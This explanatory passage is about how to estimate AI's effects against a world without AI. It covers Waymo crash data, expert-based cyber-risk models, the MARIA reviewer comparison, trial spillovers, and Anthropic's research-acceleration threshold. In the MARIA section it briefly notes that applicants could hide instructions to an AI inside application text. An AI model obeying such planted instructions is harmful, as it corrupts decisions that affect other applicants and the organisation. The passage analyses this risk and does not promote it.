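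We can calculate how much extra traffic that would take from Waymo's own crash rates. Its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, as many as human drivers would have had in about 48 million miles. If less than 18% of Waymo's mileage replaced human driving, and the rest was new traffic, its cars would have increased the total number of injury crashes. The true share is probably well above 18%, but it determines how many of the 841 crashes Waymo actually prevented.

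### Asking experts about a world without AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of crime without AI from past cases, statistics and expert judgment, then uses experts' estimates of how AI would change each part of that risk. It relies on estimates because researchers can't count crimes that never come to light, or run a trial that gives AI to some criminals and withholds it from others.

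For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 |
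| Expected damage per year | $1 million | $3.24 million |

None of the four factors rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples. Errors in the factors also multiply. If the experts set each of the four baseline figures 20% too low, the estimated damage without AI will be 41% of the true amount, and AI will appear to have a much larger effect than it does.

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack and estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven of them. In its baseline, attackers had no AI, or only AI too weak to help. Most of the statistics came from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely.

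Data collected before AI was widely used don't show what today's world would be like without it, because companies would have improved their defences and criminals would have found new targets in any case. If such changes had doubled the number of attacks since then, someone who compared today's figure with the old one would attribute all of the increase to AI. Fresh data can't solve this, because attackers already use AI.

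The researchers asked an expert to check each baseline, and they tested one of these reviewers. Before sending twelve probabilities for review, they falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that the reviewer wasn't just approving everything, but the test was small. Someone who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The test also can't detect a mistaken belief that most experts share, since the reviewer would probably hold it too.

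For one of the nine kinds of attack, a panel of nine experts estimated how much AI would help. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about the chance of success, which can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures partly so that other experts could identify which ones they dispute.

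The method has to change for the risk that people lose control of an AI. That risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is no earlier level to estimate, and all of it counts as added.

### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes researchers can observe both the old system and the new one but can't tell which makes better decisions. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation where two people score each application on a scale from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their overall scores are too far apart. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two with an AI. Nobody has a list of the applications that deserved to succeed, and rejected applicants never get the chance to show what they would have done.

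The MARIA framework compares things that the organisation can observe. For example, it checks whether a reviewer gives the same score to an application after it is reworded, and whether an AI agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other. Evaluators can also have two systems compete in games, such as one in which each tries to persuade the other.

In the case study, the AI gave fairly stable scores. Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, since a reviewer could give every application a 3. The AI generally agreed with people less than they agreed with one another, and there were early signs that it might favour large suppliers. The organisation could use these results to decide where people should check the AI's scores, but they don't show whether the AI or the people had chosen the better applications.

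The comparison relies on three assumptions. The first is that the existing process is tolerable, though nobody may ever have checked. The second is that the AI hasn't learned to reproduce the faults of past decisions. If it has, it may agree with the human reviewers because it has learned the same prejudices. The third is that the AI doesn't introduce a new kind of risk that overwhelms the existing safeguards. It might, because an applicant could hide instructions to the AI in the text of an application, which wouldn't work on a person.

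*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to argue that an AI could safely help evaluate bids for contracts. In 200 artificial cases, an AI and a person made inconsistent decisions 0.2 percentage points less often than two people did. The paper concludes that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one and slightly better.

But 0.2% of 200 cases is less than one case, so the result doesn't suggest that the new arrangement is better. Showing even that it is no worse would take more evidence. If each arrangement gave inconsistent decisions about 10% of the time, and the two sets of results were independent, chance alone could move the difference by about six percentage points either way. The organisation should decide before testing how much more inconsistency it would accept, then test enough cases to rule out a larger increase.

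### When the control group's world has changed

Even a well-run trial can mismeasure AI's effect on society if one person's use of AI affects other people. Economists call such effects spillovers. Once many people use a system, those who don't use it also live in a world it has changed.

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and an AI that improves applications makes its users twice as likely to be hired as applicants without it. Suppose another AI finds faults in software that 100 companies share. Once the AI reports a fault, every company gets the repair, including those that don't use the AI.

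| | Nobody has the AI | Half have it: users | Half have it: non-users | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a job | 10% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| Companies that hackers break into | 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A trial that gave the job-application AI to half the applicants would find that it doubled their chances of being hired. But if everyone had it, no more people would be hired than before. A trial of the security AI would find no difference between companies with and without it, even though it had prevented more than half of the break-ins. Both trials correctly measure what access does for one user when half the others have it, but not the difference between a world with the AI and a world without it.

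Spillovers may have affected the real studies too. The beginners without AI could read web pages that other people had written with AI's help. METR could stop programmers from using AI on a task, but the software they were building on might already contain AI-written code. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison share the streets with Waymo's cars, which may change how they drive.

The difference matters most when a government has to decide what to do about a widely available model. A trial with beginners estimates how much one person gains from access. The government also needs to know how many people would try to misuse the model, what they could learn from one another, and how much the same model would help those trying to stop them.

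Researchers can capture some spillovers by randomly assigning whole towns or schools instead of individuals. A town where everyone has an AI tutor can serve as a small model of a society where everyone does. This works less well for a product that people use worldwide over the internet, because the towns without it still buy goods, read news and download software from places that have it. Removing that influence completely would require randomizing whole worlds, which is impossible.

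### How fast would AI research go without AI?

Anthropic's policy depends on a baseline of this kind. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as progress twice as fast as it would be without significant contributions from AI, with automated research a plausible and substantial cause.

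Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a 9-fold overall improvement. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold improvement in a single year.

Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Suppose researchers spend half of a project writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project still takes 62.5% as long as before, so research moves only 1.6 times as fast. Even a perfect version of METR's trial would therefore not answer the main question.

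Anthropic compares the actual rate with the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and with the rate it would expect without that help. The actual rate has to be double each of these. The table shows three invented cases, in points per year on some measure of AI ability.

| What would have happened without AI | Fastest past rate | Expected rate now | Actual rate | Double both? |
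|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress would have stayed the same | 10 | 10 | 21 | Yes |
| More computing power would have sped it up | 10 | 16 | 22 | No |
| It would have slowed as ideas became harder to find | 10 | 6 | 18 | No |

In the second case, the actual rate is more than double the past rate, but half of the increase would have happened without AI. Using both comparisons prevents a false alarm. In the third case, progress is three times as fast as it would have been without AI, but still less than twice as fast as in the past, so this test doesn't detect AI's effect.

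Anthropic can look up the past rate, though that rate gets older every year. The company has to estimate the expected rate, because its researchers now work with AI. Its decision in November that it had met the threshold also relied on a forecast, since the decision was based on models the company expected to build.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal measure of AI ability had been rising steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

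A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The term here means AI systems helping scientists build the next ones.

Both accounts could be true, because they may use different baselines. A steady trend shows that progress is no faster than it used to be, but not how fast it would be now without AI. If progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 7 without AI, then AI could account for 3 of the 10 points, a major contribution, even though the yearly gain stayed the same.

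More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that releases four models a year, each 3 points better than the last, makes as much progress as one that releases two, each 6 points better.

A company could try to measure how fast research would progress without AI by having one team work without it. But that team would still use software, data and discoveries from colleagues who had AI, so it would probably progress faster than a company with no AI. Its members might also have lost some of their skills, which would slow them down. The company would learn how much AI helps one team today, but it would still have to estimate how fast the field would have moved if nobody had ever used AI for research.
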